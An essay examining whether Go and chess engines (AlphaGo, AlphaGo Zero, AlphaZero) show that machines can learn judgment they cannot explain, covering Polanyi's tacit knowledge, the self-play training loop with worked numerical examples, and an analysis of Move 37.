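# Go and Chess Engines as Evidence That Machines Can Learn Judgment They Cannot Explain

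## Tacit judgment and the argument from game engines

Google's AI laboratory DeepMind made AlphaGo, a computer program that plays the board game Go, and a successor, AlphaZero, which plays Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess). In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a South Korean professional with 18 world titles, by four games to one. Before AlphaGo, decades of work had brought Go programs only to amateur level, according to *AlphaGo*, DeepMind's own account of the project.

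AlphaGo learned from human games and then from playing against itself, while AlphaZero started with only the rules and learned entirely from self-play. Nobody wrote down for either program what makes a position good, and neither program can explain its moves. Writers on AI often cite them as proof that a machine can acquire expert intuition through practice. Some also expect machines to acquire research taste this way. Research taste is the skill of choosing problems, designing experiments and interpreting results, which good scientists also find hard to explain. That inference depends on what kind of knowledge intuition is and how closely the games resemble research.

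### Knowing more than one can tell

The modern discussion of such knowledge begins with Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who turned to philosophy. "We can know more than we can tell", he wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), giving the example of a face that one can pick out among a million without being able to say how. *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) had already distinguished knowing a thing by attending to it from knowing a thing by relying on it while attending to something else. A cyclist attends to the ride and relies on many small muscular adjustments. She must know how to make them, since she stays upright, but she cannot list them and may be wrong about how she balances. The two ways of knowing also interfere with each other, as when a batsman looks at his bat instead of the ball and loses the stroke.

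Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a person uses reliably but cannot fully state. Polanyi applied the idea to diagnosis and classification as well as bodily skills. He thought a textbook's list of symptoms was useless to a medical student who had not learned to apply it at the bedside, and he said much the same of taxonomists, who need years of practice to classify new insects. Attempts to make such knowledge explicit tend to fall short. The British police of his day had slides of 550 facial features from which a witness could assemble a likeness, but the composite served only as one clue among others.

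In 2014 the economist David Autor applied this idea to automation and called the resulting problem "Polanyi's paradox". A conventional program follows steps that a programmer has written down, and a programmer can write down only what somebody can state. Tasks that people perform by tacit knowledge are therefore hard to program, even when people perform them easily. Autor's examples range from cracking an egg on the edge of a bowl to developing a hypothesis about a poorly understood phenomenon. The paradox concerns conventional programming, and Autor pointed to machine learning, in which a program infers rules from examples, as a possible way around it.

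### Why chess yielded to written rules and Go did not

In chess, two players move pieces of unequal power, and a player wins by checkmate, an attack on the enemy king that it cannot escape. Many games between strong players end in draws. Players keep a rough count of material, in which a pawn is worth one point, a knight or bishop three, a rook five, and a queen nine. Deliberately giving up material for some other advantage is called a sacrifice.

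The rules of Go are simpler, and *The Mystery of Go* (Good, 1965) explains them for newcomers. Black and White take turns placing stones on the 361 intersections of a 19-by-19 grid, and a stone never moves once it is down. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. An opponent who fills the last liberty captures the group. A group with two separate enclosed spaces, or eyes, is safe because the opponent cannot legally fill one while the other is open. One tactic, the ladder, chases a group diagonally across the board, and a single stone far away in its path can reverse the outcome. The game ends when both players pass in succession and agree which of the remaining stones cannot avoid capture, and the player who controls more territory wins.

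Twentieth-century programmers of both Go and chess needed an evaluation function, a formula that turns a position into a number. Chess players could help write one, as they did for IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov by 3.5 points to 2.5 in 1997. In *Deep Blue*, Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001) describe its evaluation as essentially a sum of the values assigned to about 8,000 patterns that the machine's chips recognised. To evaluate rooks, the chip checked each column for an enemy pawn, enemy pieces guarding the far end, a friendly pawn in the way and how central the column was, then looked up a number in a table. The engineers created and tuned the large majority of these features by hand. They added some after problems appeared in the 1996 games against Kasparov or in test games against the grandmaster Joel Benjamin.

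Deep Blue's evaluation formula was hardly a full statement of what a grandmaster knows. When the team ran an automatic tuning tool on the values for pawn shelter (the pawns that protect a king), they found that the hand-set numbers were systematically too low. Deep Blue could tolerate such errors because it examined an average of 126 million positions a second in its longer searches, and look-ahead corrects much that a crude formula gets wrong. Chess seemed to rely less on tacit judgment than Go partly because a machine could win with a rough statement of the game's principles and enough calculation.

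Go players had no rough statement of comparable quality. Good, a mathematician, thought the principles of Go "more qualitative and mysterious than in chess", and he noted that strong players often cannot give a novice a convincing reason for preferring one move to another. They may call a move influential, too timid, or too close to the enemy. Good wrote that a computer could play by such remarks if somebody turned them into precise quantities, but hardly anyone had made progress on this. He gave a program that learns as the alternative.

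Thirty-six years later, little had changed. Bouzy and Cazenave (2001), in *Computer Go*, a survey by two Go programmers, call the evaluation function the biggest obstacle in the field. A program can count the points that each side occupies or surrounds, but the count is right only once every point is explicitly settled. On a full-size board that takes about 720 moves, whereas people stop after about 250 because they can already see who owns what. Bouzy and Cazenave remark of one such finished position that the knowledge needed to explain why certain points belong to Black would take too long to set out. Programmers therefore tried to formalise the players' own concepts (group, influence, life and death), and each arrived at a different formula. The results were poor. Martin Müller, a computer Go researcher, gave the program Many Faces of Go 29 extra stones at the start and still beat it.

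Bouzy and Cazenave attribute this gap to the difficulty of judging who stands better in Go. A common explanation is the size of the game, and DeepMind stresses the 10^170 possible configurations of the board. Size matters, but Bouzy and Cazenave give good reason to doubt that it fully explains the gap. Go on a 9-by-9 board has about 10^40 positions, fewer than the 10^50 of chess, and programs were still far weaker than people at it. Go-moku, a five-in-a-row game, has about 10^100 positions on a 15-by-15 board, and a program had already solved it.

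Professionals describe their own judgment in terms close to Polanyi's. *Michael Redmond on Intuition* transcribes remarks that Redmond, an American professional of the top rank (9-dan), made while commentating on the match with Lee Sedol. He called intuition "something that we know, but we don't really know why we know it", and attributed it to a half-memory of all the variations a player has studied over decades. If Redmond is right, intuition of this kind is stored experience, and it is at least plausible that a machine could store experience too.

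### The parts of an engine

AlphaGo and AlphaZero use a neural network where Deep Blue used a table of hand-set values. A neural network is a very large formula whose numbers come from training. One part of it, the policy, gives each legal move a probability, and another part, the value, estimates from a position who will win. AlphaGo kept the two in separate networks. A move's prior is the probability the policy gives it before any look-ahead.

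The engine then uses Monte Carlo tree search to explore possible continuations, guided by policy and value, and chooses its move from the results. An engine that picks moves without search is playing as a raw network. The system trains through self-play, which means it plays against itself and learns from who won.

Elo is the usual scale for comparing players. The difference between two ratings gives the expected score per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as 0.5. A player rated *d* points higher should score 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)), which is about 0.76 for a 200-point lead and 0.91 for a 400-point lead. Good estimated that Go had about thirty distinguishable grades of player, each a two-to-one favourite over the grade below, which corresponds to steps of about 120 Elo points.

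Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, said in an interview during the match, *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on how AI will shape the future*, that tree search was about ten years old by then and that the neural networks added "this aspect of intuition, if you want to call it that". His hedge is reasonable, because the policy and value networks serve the same function as a player's intuition but may not work in the same way.

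### Three meanings of "inarticulable"

People who call an engine's judgment inarticulable may mean any of three things:

- The system cannot state its reasons.
- Nobody has yet stated them.
- Nobody could state them.

The claims differ a good deal in strength, and Polanyi's own examples show that a weaker one can be true when a stronger one is false. He cites experiments in which the psychologists Lazarus and McCleary showed people nonsense syllables and followed certain ones with an electric shock. The subjects came to anticipate the shock when a "shock syllable" appeared, yet they named the wrong syllables when questioned. They could not state what they were responding to, but the experimenters could, since they had chosen the syllables. In another experiment, by Hefferline and colleagues, people learned to silence an unpleasant noise with a muscular twitch too slight for them to feel.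 Polanyi calls such knowledge "unspecifiable in a stronger sense", but again only the subjects were unable to specify it. The researchers had recorded the twitch by amplifying its electrical signal a million times.

An engine's lack of explanation is even weaker evidence of tacit judgment. A person who cannot explain a move has usually tried to, but AlphaGo's networks have no way to output a reason. They produce only move probabilities and an estimate of the winner, so their output would contain no reasons even if they had learned something any beginner could put into a sentence.

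Judgment is inarticulable in the strict sense only if nobody could put it into words. That is much harder to support than the claim that nobody has yet stated the reasons for an engine's judgment, which may stop being true whenever someone studies the engine closely enough. Anyone with a network's file can print out its numbers, so the strict claim has to be that no statement short enough for a person to understand and use would capture what the network does. Polanyi makes a related argument that motion studies of a skill are always incomplete, and that a pupil must discover for himself the knack of putting the pieces together. But this shows that words alone do not confer a skill, and someone could still describe quite accurately what the skilled person responds to.

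### The argument in steps

Set out in full, the argument from game engines to research runs as follows:

1. Engines judge positions better than the best human experts.
2. They learned to do so through practice, without anyone stating rules of good play.
3. The judgment of a good researcher is the same kind of thing.
4. So a machine could learn research judgment through practice.

None of the steps requires judgment that is impossible to put into words. Step 2 requires only that nobody had supplied the rules when training began, so it would still hold if someone later extracted them from the finished network. Claiming that the judgment can never be put into words makes the engines sound more impressive but doesn't strengthen the argument.

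Match results support step 1 less directly than they seem to, because winning depends on both judgment and calculation. Deep Blue also beat a world champion, and few people credit it with fine judgment. The relevant evidence is how well the network plays with the search switched off, along with any positions where its estimate is plainly wrong.

Step 2 depends on how the engines trained. AlphaGo began with thousands of expert games, so part of what it learned was a copy of human tacit knowledge. AlphaZero is a cleaner case because it trained without human games, but its programmers still gave it the exact, explicit rules of the game, including the rule that decides who has won.

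No result from Go or chess can establish step 3, because it is a claim about research. Polanyi lends it some support, since he counts much of what universities teach in laboratories and hospitals among the tacit skills. His examples there, however, are mostly of recognition (naming a specimen, diagnosing a disease), and choosing a problem to work on is arguably a different matter. Even if research judgment is as tacit as judgment in Go, it does not follow that a machine can learn it through practice. By the mid-1990s TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that learned only by playing against itself, was on a par with the best human players. In 2001 Bouzy and Cazenave judged the same learning method the quickest way to build an average Go program, and nobody knew how to build a strong one. Expert judgment in backgammon is presumably tacit too, so tacitness alone cannot explain why the method had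 produced a strong program in one game and not the other. Assessing step 3 therefore requires comparing learning conditions: what feedback a player gets and a researcher does not, how fast it comes, and how often the learner can try again.

Step 4 follows from the others only in a weak form, that such learning is possible in principle. Most people who make the argument want the stronger claim that methods like those behind AlphaZero would work on research with the feedback research provides. The direct test is to train systems on research decisions and measure whether their choices improve.

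## How self-play turns wins and losses into judgment

DeepMind trained AlphaGo in separate stages. In 2017 it replaced those stages with a single repeating loop in a new program, AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games. AlphaZero runs the same loop with a few changes for chess and shogi.

### AlphaGo: imitation, then self-play

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015. The team first trained a policy network to imitate human players. It used 30 million positions from the KGS Go Server, an online playing site, and the network learned to give a high probability to the move the human player had chosen. On positions held back for testing, the network's first choice matched the human move 57.0% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier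 result from another group. The team also trained a much cruder policy that matched the human move only 24.2% of the time but took 2 microseconds to pick a move instead of 3 milliseconds.

A network that predicts human moves copies human mistakes too. In the next stage, the team had a copy of the imitating network play against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. The program received no reward until the end of a game, when a win counted as +1 and a loss as −1. Training then made every move by the winner somewhat more likely and every move by the loser somewhat less likely. This method is imprecise because a loser's good moves become less likely along with the bad ones, and such errors average out only over many games. The resulting network still won more than 80% of its games against the imitating network.

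Next, the team tried training the value network on complete human games, but the network memorised them. Neighbouring positions in a game differ by one stone but share the same result, so the network could do well by recognising the game. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the games it had trained on and 0.37 on new ones. The team then had the improved policy play 30 million separate games against itself and trained the network on one position from each. The error was now 0.226 on training positions and 0.234 on new ones, so the network judged unfamiliar positions almost as well as familiar ones.

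Earlier Go programs usually estimated who was ahead with rollouts, playing a position out to the end many times with quick, rough moves and counting the wins. Silver and colleagues' value network learned to estimate the outcome directly from the position. They found that a single evaluation by the network was nearly as accurate as a set of rollouts played by their strong self-play policy, and took 15,000 times less computation.

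The finished program combined these parts in a tree search. It scored each new position by averaging the value network's estimate with the result of one fast rollout. The self-play network was the stronger player, but AlphaGo played better when the search took its prior move probabilities from the network trained to imitate people. The team attributed this to people considering a varied set of promising moves, while training on wins concentrates the probability on one move. If so, the first AlphaGo still depended on human taste for its candidate moves, which makes it weak evidence that a machine can acquire such taste by itself.

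### The AlphaGo Zero loop

AlphaGo Zero removed that dependence. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, used one neural network with two outputs, a policy and a value. Its input is the stones on the board now and over the seven previous moves, plus whose turn it is. At the start its internal numbers are random, so both outputs are meaningless. Training then repeats four steps:

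1. The program plays a game against itself, running a tree search guided by the current network before every move.
2. The game ends, and the rules determine who won.
3. For each position in the game, the program stores what the search recommended and whether the player to move went on to win.
4. Training adjusts the network so that its policy comes closer to the search's recommendation and its value comes closer to the result. The adjusted network guides the search in later games.

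The search improves on the network because it can try moves out. The rules of Go act as a simulator, a program that returns the exact consequence of any action, cheaply and repeatably. AlphaGo Zero runs 1,600 simulations for each move. Each one starts from the current position and follows moves through the tree explored so far, picking at every position *s* the move *a* with the highest total of

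Q(s,a) + U(s,a), where U(s,a) = c_puct · P(s,a) · √(Σ_b N(s,b)) / (1 + N(s,a))

*Q* is the average value from earlier simulations that passed through the move, and *U* is a bonus for moves worth exploring further. *P* is the move's prior, and *N* is the number of earlier simulations that tried it. The sum over all legal moves *b* counts every visit to the position, and the constant c_puct sets how much the bonus matters. The bonus grows with the prior and shrinks as the move is visited more, so the search is guided mainly by the network's priors at first and by *Q* later.

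Suppose a position has three plausible moves with priors of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and let c_puct be 1. After 16 visits, the search has tried the moves 3, 9 and 4 times, and their average values are 0.3, 0.1 and −0.1. The bonuses are 0.20, 0.20 and 0.24, which gives totals of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.14. The next simulation tries the first move, although it had the lowest prior.

When a simulation reaches a position not yet in the tree, the network evaluates it once. The policy output supplies priors for the moves available there, and the value output is added to the running average of each move that led to it. AlphaGo Zero uses no rollouts. If a simulation reaches the end of the game, the program scores the position by the rules instead of using the network.

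At the end of the search, each move's share of the visits becomes its search probability, written π. If the three moves ended with 1,120, 320 and 160 of the 1,600 visits, π would be (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). The first move would be the clear favourite despite its poor prior.

A program that learns only from its own games could keep repeating the same moves and never try better ones. To prevent this, DeepMind had the program mix random noise into the network's priors for the current position, with a weight of one quarter, so that the search occasionally tries moves it would otherwise skip. For the first 30 moves of a training game, the program also picks moves at random in proportion to their visits in the search. After that, it always plays the most visited move.

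### The loss and a worked example

Training needs a number that says how far the network's outputs are from their targets. This number is the loss, *l*, and training changes the network in small steps that reduce it:

l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

The symbols have the following meanings:

- *z* is the result of the game for the player to move in that position: +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.
- *v* is the network's value output, its prediction of *z*, between −1 and +1.
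- π is the list of search probabilities, one for each move.
- *p* is the list of probabilities that the network's policy gave to the same moves without search.
- π·log *p* means that one multiplies each search probability by the natural logarithm of the matching policy probability and adds up the products.
- θ stands for all the adjustable numbers in the network, and ‖θ‖² is the sum of their squares.
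- *c* is a small constant, 0.0001 in AlphaGo Zero. The last term is the regularisation, which discourages large values of θ and so makes it harder for the network to memorise its training games.

In the earlier position with three moves, the policy gave *p* = (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) and the search returned π = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). The network's value was *v* = 0.2, which corresponds to a 60% chance of winning. The player to move won, so *z* = 1.

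The value term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. The policy term is −(0.7 × log 0.2 + 0.2 × log 0.5 + 0.1 × log 0.3), or 1.13 + 0.14 + 0.12, which is about 1.39. Most of the policy term comes from the first move, which received 70% of the search's visits but only 20% of the network's probability.

Training pushes *v* up from 0.2 towards 1. It also raises the first move's probability from 0.2 towards 0.7 and lowers the other two, from 0.5 towards 0.2 and from 0.3 towards 0.1. Each step covers only a small part of the distance and averages over 2,048 positions from different games. Even if *p* matched π exactly, the policy term would still be about 0.80, its minimum for this π, because π gives some probability to all three moves.

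The outcome of one game is a noisy guide to the quality of a position, since a player can win from a bad position if the opponent blunders. Minimizing the squared error averages out this noise over many games. If the player to move wins 60% of the games that pass through similar positions, the value that gives the smallest average error is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−1) = 0.2. The network in the example may therefore have been right, and although training on this win raises its estimate, training on later losses will lower it again.

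Suppose the player had lost instead. The value term would be (−1 − 0.2)² = 1.44 and *v* would move down, but the policy term would be the same. Training would still make the first move more likely, because the policy's target comes from the search, not from who won that game. This differs from AlphaGo's self-play stage, where a loss counted against every move the loser had made. In AlphaGo Zero, wins and losses affect the policy indirectly. They train the value output, which steers later searches, and those searches set new targets for the policy.

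This also suggests how the loop can start from random play. Near the end of a game, simulations reach finished positions that the rules can score, so both the search and the results are informative there even when the network is useless. The network can then learn to judge earlier positions by building on its judgment of later ones. Silver and colleagues do not show that learning spread backwards in this way, but it seems the most likely explanation.

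### Why imitating a search improves a player

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) published much the same loop in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, five months before DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero. They named it Expert Iteration, calling the search the expert and the network the apprentice. The expert slowly works out strong moves, one position at a time. The apprentice learns to imitate the expert, then makes it stronger by guiding its search towards promising moves. They compare this to a person who improves their intuition through repeated deep study, then studies more productively because of it.

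Search and the neural network need each other because they are good at different things. *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) explains that a search finds strong actions from a single position but learns nothing that carries over to another, while a neural network can generalise. Search alone would therefore start from nothing at every move. A network trained only on wins and losses, like AlphaGo's in its self-play stage, would have to discover good plans as well as remember them.

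Anthony and colleagues tested the pieces separately in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board with an unbroken chain of stones. They ran a tree search without a neural network, using 10,000 simulations a move, and trained two networks on 100,000 of its decisions. One network learned to predict only the move the search chose, while the other learned the full distribution of the search's visits across possible moves, as in AlphaGo Zero. The two networks predicted the search's chosen move about equally well, with error rates of 47.0% and 47.7%, but the one trained on the visits was stronger by about 50 Elo points, plus or minus 13.

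The reason is that visit shares indicate how serious a mistake would be. If a search divides its visits almost evenly between two moves, they are probably about equally good, and confusing them does little harm. In the three-move example, training on the chosen move alone would push the second move's probability towards zero, while training on the visit shares would keep it at 0.2. The difference matters again in the next round, when the network's probabilities determine which moves the search examines.

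After three more batches of 100,000 decisions, the network won 87 of 162 games against the search that it had learned from. The network chose each move from a single look at the board, without any simulations, while the search ran 10,000. When Anthony and colleagues then used the network to guide the same search, the combination beat the original search in 97% of games. Doubling the original's simulations had raised its win rate to only 56%. Hex on a 9-by-9 board is far smaller than Go, so it does not follow that a Go network could match its own search. But the experiment shows both halves of the loop working, since the network learned quick judgment from the search and then made the search better.

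### Three days and 4.9 million games

In its first full run, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in about three days, or about 19 games a second. A person who played ten games a day would need more than 1,300 years to play as many. The program ran 1,600 simulations for each move, which took about 0.4 seconds. The network trained on 700,000 batches of 2,048 positions, or about 1.4 billion examples, many of them drawn more than once from the same games.

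After every 1,000 training steps, DeepMind had the new network play 400 games against the best one so far, and replaced the best one only if the new one won more than 55%. The best network then played the next 25,000 games against itself. To save time, the program resigned positions it judged lost, but in a tenth of the games it played on so that the team could measure how often it would have resigned a game it could have won. They kept that rate below 5%.

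After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, which had taken several months to train. After 72 hours, it beat that version 100 games to 0 under the same time limits as the Lee Sedol match. AlphaGo Zero ran on a single machine with four TPUs, Google's specialised chips, while the older program used 48.

In *AlphaGo Zero*, a plain-language account for DeepMind's website, Silver and Hassabis (2017) credit the new learning algorithm above all. The paper's measurements suggest that the network's design also mattered a great deal. Silver and colleagues trained four networks on the same stored games and gave each the same search. Using a residual network instead of the older type that played Lee Sedol added more than 600 Elo points, and merging the policy and value into one network added about 600 more. The 100–0 score therefore cannot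 show how much AlphaGo Zero gained by giving up human games.

A better comparison is with AlphaGo Master, which beat top professionals by 60 games to 0 online in January 2017. Master used the same learning algorithm and type of network as AlphaGo Zero, but it started from human games and used some hand-made descriptions of the position. In a tournament at five seconds a move, the version that beat Lee Sedol rated 3,739 and Master rated 4,858. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days on 29 million games, rated 5,185. Master had therefore made most of the improvement over the older program, even though it began by copying people. AlphaGo Zero still beat Master by 89 games to 11. Human games were clearly unnecessary, and they may have held Master back slightly, although AlphaGo Zero's longer training and larger network make it hard to be sure.

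To compare practice with imitation more directly, the team trained a network of the same design to predict human moves. This network matched the professional's move in 54.3% of test positions, against 49.0% for the self-taught network, but it played worse, and AlphaGo Zero overtook it within the first 24 hours. The self-taught network therefore had not simply learned to copy human judgment more closely. The paper is inconsistent about which network better predicted the winners of professional games. The text says the imitator did, but the table of errors gives the self-taught network the lower figure, 0.177 against 0.207.

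AlphaGo Zero learned Go in a partly familiar order. After three hours it chased captures greedily, as human beginners do, and after 19 hours its games showed a grasp of influence, territory and which groups were safe. But it came to understand ladders only much later, although they are among the first things a human beginner learns. A teacher can explain a ladder in a sentence or two, and the pupil can then follow the zigzag across the board. The network had to learn the pattern from games in which the ladder's outcome made a difference. How easily a person can explain an idea seems not to have predicted how easily the network would learn it through self-play.

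AlphaGo Zero started with a little more than the rules. Silver and colleagues also gave it a scoring method that works even when the players stop before settling every boundary, a network laid out like the board's grid, and the fact that a Go position means the same when rotated or reflected. They tuned the search settings on a preliminary run. None of this describes what a good position looks like. But the rules and the scoring method provide an exact simulator and a win signal, meaning an unambiguous result that shows whether a whole course of action succeeded, and the self-play loop needs both.

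### From Go to chess and shogi

Go suits this kind of program unusually well. The rules are the same everywhere on the board, every move is the placing of a stone or a pass, and somebody always wins under the scoring that DeepMind used. In chess a pawn moves only forward, a queen can cross the board in one move, and many games are drawn. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, the preliminary paper on AlphaZero, kept the loop and the loss and changed what depended on Go:

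- A draw counts as *z* = 0, and the value output predicts the expected result instead of the chance of winning.
- AlphaZero does not rotate or reflect positions. AlphaGo Zero had used this symmetry to get eight training examples from each position.
- The policy covers the moves of the new games. In chess it has 4,672 entries, each naming a square to move from and a way of moving, and the program sets the illegal ones to zero.
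- One network changes continually and always plays the training games, with no 55% test before a new version takes over.
- The noise in the priors depends on how many legal moves a game typically offers. The other search settings are the same in all three games.

The program ran 800 simulations per move in training, half as many as AlphaGo Zero. It played 44 million training games of chess in nine hours and 24 million of shogi in twelve. 5,000 TPUs generated the games in parallel, which is why it took so little time. A single TPU would have needed about five years to generate the chess games.

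DeepMind used the same general method for every game but trained a separate network for each, so nothing that AlphaZero learned about chess helped it at shogi.

The best chess programs before AlphaZero used alpha-beta search, which assumes that both sides will choose the line that scores best for them and passes a single score back up the tree. Programs that used traditional Monte Carlo tree search had been much weaker, so it was not obvious that AlphaZero's version would work for chess. The preliminary paper suggests that Monte Carlo search is better suited to a neural network, whose estimates are sometimes badly wrong. Alpha-beta search always picks the best-looking score, so it tends to pick out the errors. AlphaZero averages over many positions, so the errors partly cancel. This explanation is plausible, but the paper does not test it by running alpha-beta search with AlphaZero's network.

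The final paper by Silver, Hubert and colleagues, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, reports longer matches against the leading programs. In 1,000 games of chess against Stockfish, the 2016 computer champion, AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. It won 91.2% of its shogi games against Elmo, the 2017 computer champion. In Go, it won 61% of its games against a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days, even though AlphaGo Zero used the board's symmetry to get eight times as much training data from its games and AlphaZero did not. Repeated training runs reached similar strength, so the results did not depend on a lucky start.

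### No step asks for a reason

The loss compares the network's predicted result with the actual result of the game, and its move probabilities with the share of search visits each move received. The network doesn't output an explanation of why a move is good, so training neither rewards nor penalises one. A network that produced the right numbers for reasons no Go player would recognise would score exactly as well as one whose internal workings matched a textbook.

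The search briefly contains something close to a reason for a move. When a player says that a move fails because the opponent cuts here and then captures there, the explanation is a sequence of moves, and the search tree holds many such sequences along with their estimated values. Training uses almost none of this information. Anthony and colleagues note that each search result in Hex takes up well under a kilobyte, because they keep only a score for each available move. AlphaGo Zero likewise trains on the share of visits each move received at the top of the tree and discards the variations that produced those shares. After millions of such examples, the network can often pick the move that a search would have ranked highest, but it has no record of the lines that made the move look good.

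Michael Redmond's description of intuition as a half-memory of variations fits this process fairly well. It also weakens the idea that the engines found something that cannot be put into words. Part of what cannot be read from the network is ordinary calculation that training discarded, and anyone can recover it for a particular position by running the search again.

Before each practice move, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero ran hundreds of exact trials of what might happen next, and the policy learned from those trials. This differs from practice in the everyday sense of playing a lot and noticing what wins, though AlphaGo's self-play stage came closest to that. Training a researcher's judgment by the same method would require a practical procedure that reliably makes better research decisions than the current network does, so that the network has something to imitate.

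## Move 37: intuition or calculation

On 10 March 2016, in the second game of the Seoul match, AlphaGo played the move people most often cite as proof of machine intuition. Playing Black, it placed its 19th stone in a fairly open area on the right, diagonally in front of a single white stone. Go players call this a shoulder hit. It presses the opposing stone towards the edge of the board, so the opponent gains territory along the side while the attacker gains influence, which is stones that will help in later fights elsewhere.

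Players count lines from the edge, and a stone's purpose depends heavily on its line. *Innovations of AlphaGo* (Baker and Fan, 2017) quotes a saying that the fourth line brings influence, the third brings territory and the second brings only defeat. A shoulder hit is normally played on the fourth line, against a stone on the third. AlphaGo played on the fifth line against a stone on the fourth, which offered Lee Sedol a wider strip of territory than players thought it wise to give away.

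### The reaction in Seoul

*The mystery behind AlphaGo's Move 37* (2016) records the first responses. One of the two English-language commentators called it "a very strange move", and the other thought it was a mistake. Fan Hui, who was by then advising DeepMind, said he had never seen a human play it. In the documentary *AlphaGo*, transcribed by Coconote, he said more bluntly that people avoid the move because "It's just bad. We don't know why." His first verdict, which turned out to be wrong, is a good example of tacit judgment, since he was confident but could give no reason.

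In the film, Lee had already gone out to smoke when Aja Huang, the DeepMind researcher who placed AlphaGo's stones, played move 37, though some press reports said Lee left the room in shock. He took more than 12 minutes to reply, or nearly 15 according to press accounts, when a minute or two would have been normal. He went on to lose. DeepMind quotes him as saying later that he had thought AlphaGo merely calculated probabilities until he saw this move: "Surely, AlphaGo is creative."

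AlphaGo's win does not show that the move was strong. Hassabis later called it critical to the win, in a text for a 2019 exhibition at the Barbican Centre, but accounts from the day of the game emphasize other parts of the game. Google's *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* (2016) quotes Yoo Changhyuk, a Korean 9-dan professional, who blamed mistakes Lee made in the endgame when short of time. The British Go Association's *AlphaGo makes it two in a row!* (2016) says that AlphaGo outclassed Lee in the centre during the middle game, and that Lee was only a few points behind when he resigned.

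The game as a whole is better evidence of judgment than move 37. According to the American Go E-Journal, Hassabis said that AlphaGo was confident of winning from about the midpoint, when the professional commentators could not tell who was ahead. This suggests that the program could assess a whole position better than the commentators could, although its estimate came from its search as well as its value network.

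### What "one in ten thousand" measures

Most retellings add that Move 37 had a probability of one in ten thousand. The figure comes from David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, and it is the program's estimate of the chance that a human would play there. During the game, Silver knew no more about the move than anyone else watching. *The mystery behind AlphaGo's Move 37* reports that he later went back to the control room and looked up AlphaGo's calculations. He explained that such probabilities guide which moves the program considers. Silver gives the same account himself in the film.

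A post on Google's blog at the end of the match likewise gives the figure as the chance of the move "being played by a human". DeepMind's page on AlphaGo now describes it less specifically as the chance of the move "being used", which readers could easily take to mean that AlphaGo itself was unlikely to choose it.

The number is the move's prior, which came from the policy network that DeepMind had trained to imitate human players. It measures how unusual the move was, not how good it was. About 325 points were empty, so somebody choosing among them at random would have picked this one roughly 30 times as often as the network predicted a person would. The low figure therefore reflects what the network had learned about human players, who avoid shoulder hits on the fifth line.

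The figure is likely to be rough, because a network's estimates are less reliable for moves with such tiny priors, and Silver did not report how often people actually play them. The 2016 paper describes training on games from an online server, whose players were mostly not top professionals. Fan said in 2019 that no experienced player would ever have chosen the move, a stronger claim than the figure supports. Google's post gives the same odds for a move that a person did play, Lee's move 78, which won him the fourth game.

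### How a search overrules its prior

A move with a tiny prior starts with a tiny exploration bonus, but the bonus grows as long as the search continues without trying it.

Some assumed numbers show the effect. Let the constant c_puct be 5, and suppose that the search has run 100,000 simulations without once trying a move whose prior is 0.0001. The move's bonus is

5 × 0.0001 × √100,000 / (1 + 0) ≈ 0.16.

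A rival move with a prior of 0.4 has received 60,000 of those simulations, so its bonus is

5 × 0.4 × √100,000 / (1 + 60,000) ≈ 0.01.

The rival's prior is 4,000 times as large as the unlikely move's, but the unlikely move's bonus is now 15 times as large as the rival's. After only 100 simulations, the rival had the larger bonus. It had 60 visits and a bonus of about 0.33, while the unlikely move's bonus was 5 × 0.0001 × √100, or 0.005. A short search would almost never try the unlikely move, but a long one may.

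Whether the search tries the unlikely move also depends on the values. Suppose values run from −1 to +1 and an untried move counts as 0. Leaving other candidates aside, the search tries the unlikely move once the rival move's average value is below about 0.15, which corresponds to a winning chance of 57%. If the rival's average is higher, the search takes longer to try the unlikely move.

The first trial cuts the unlikely move's bonus in half, to about 0.08, and further trials soon make it negligible. After that, the move depends on its average value. If the network's estimate after the move is poor, the search drops it for a long time. If the estimate is 0.2 and the rival move averages 0.1, the totals, including bonuses, are 0.28 and 0.11, and the search keeps returning to the unlikely move as long as its average stays high enough. AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits, so the unlikely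 move still needs more than 60,000 to overtake its rival. This is feasible because AlphaGo examined about 60,000 positions a second.

Silver reported the prior for Move 37 but not its average value or visits, so nobody outside DeepMind can replay the decision this way. We can still safely conclude that favourable evaluations overrode the prior, because a move with almost no prior can't collect the most visits any other way. Bailey (2017) draws the same conclusion in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* and credits the value network, arguing that AlphaGo's other source of evaluations, the fast rollouts, used a policy trained on human moves. Bailey's explanation is likely but not certain, since human-like play after Move 37 could also have ended in wins for Black.

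Bailey also notes that nothing in the published method guarantees that the search will try every legal move. AlphaGo's training and search both involved chance, so another training run might never have taught the value network to rate such positions highly, and another search might have missed the move.

### Was it intuition?

If intuition means an immediate sense of where to play, AlphaGo's counterpart is its policy network, which gave Move 37 a very low probability. By this definition, the move is an example of calculation correcting intuition, nearly the opposite of what people usually cite it for.

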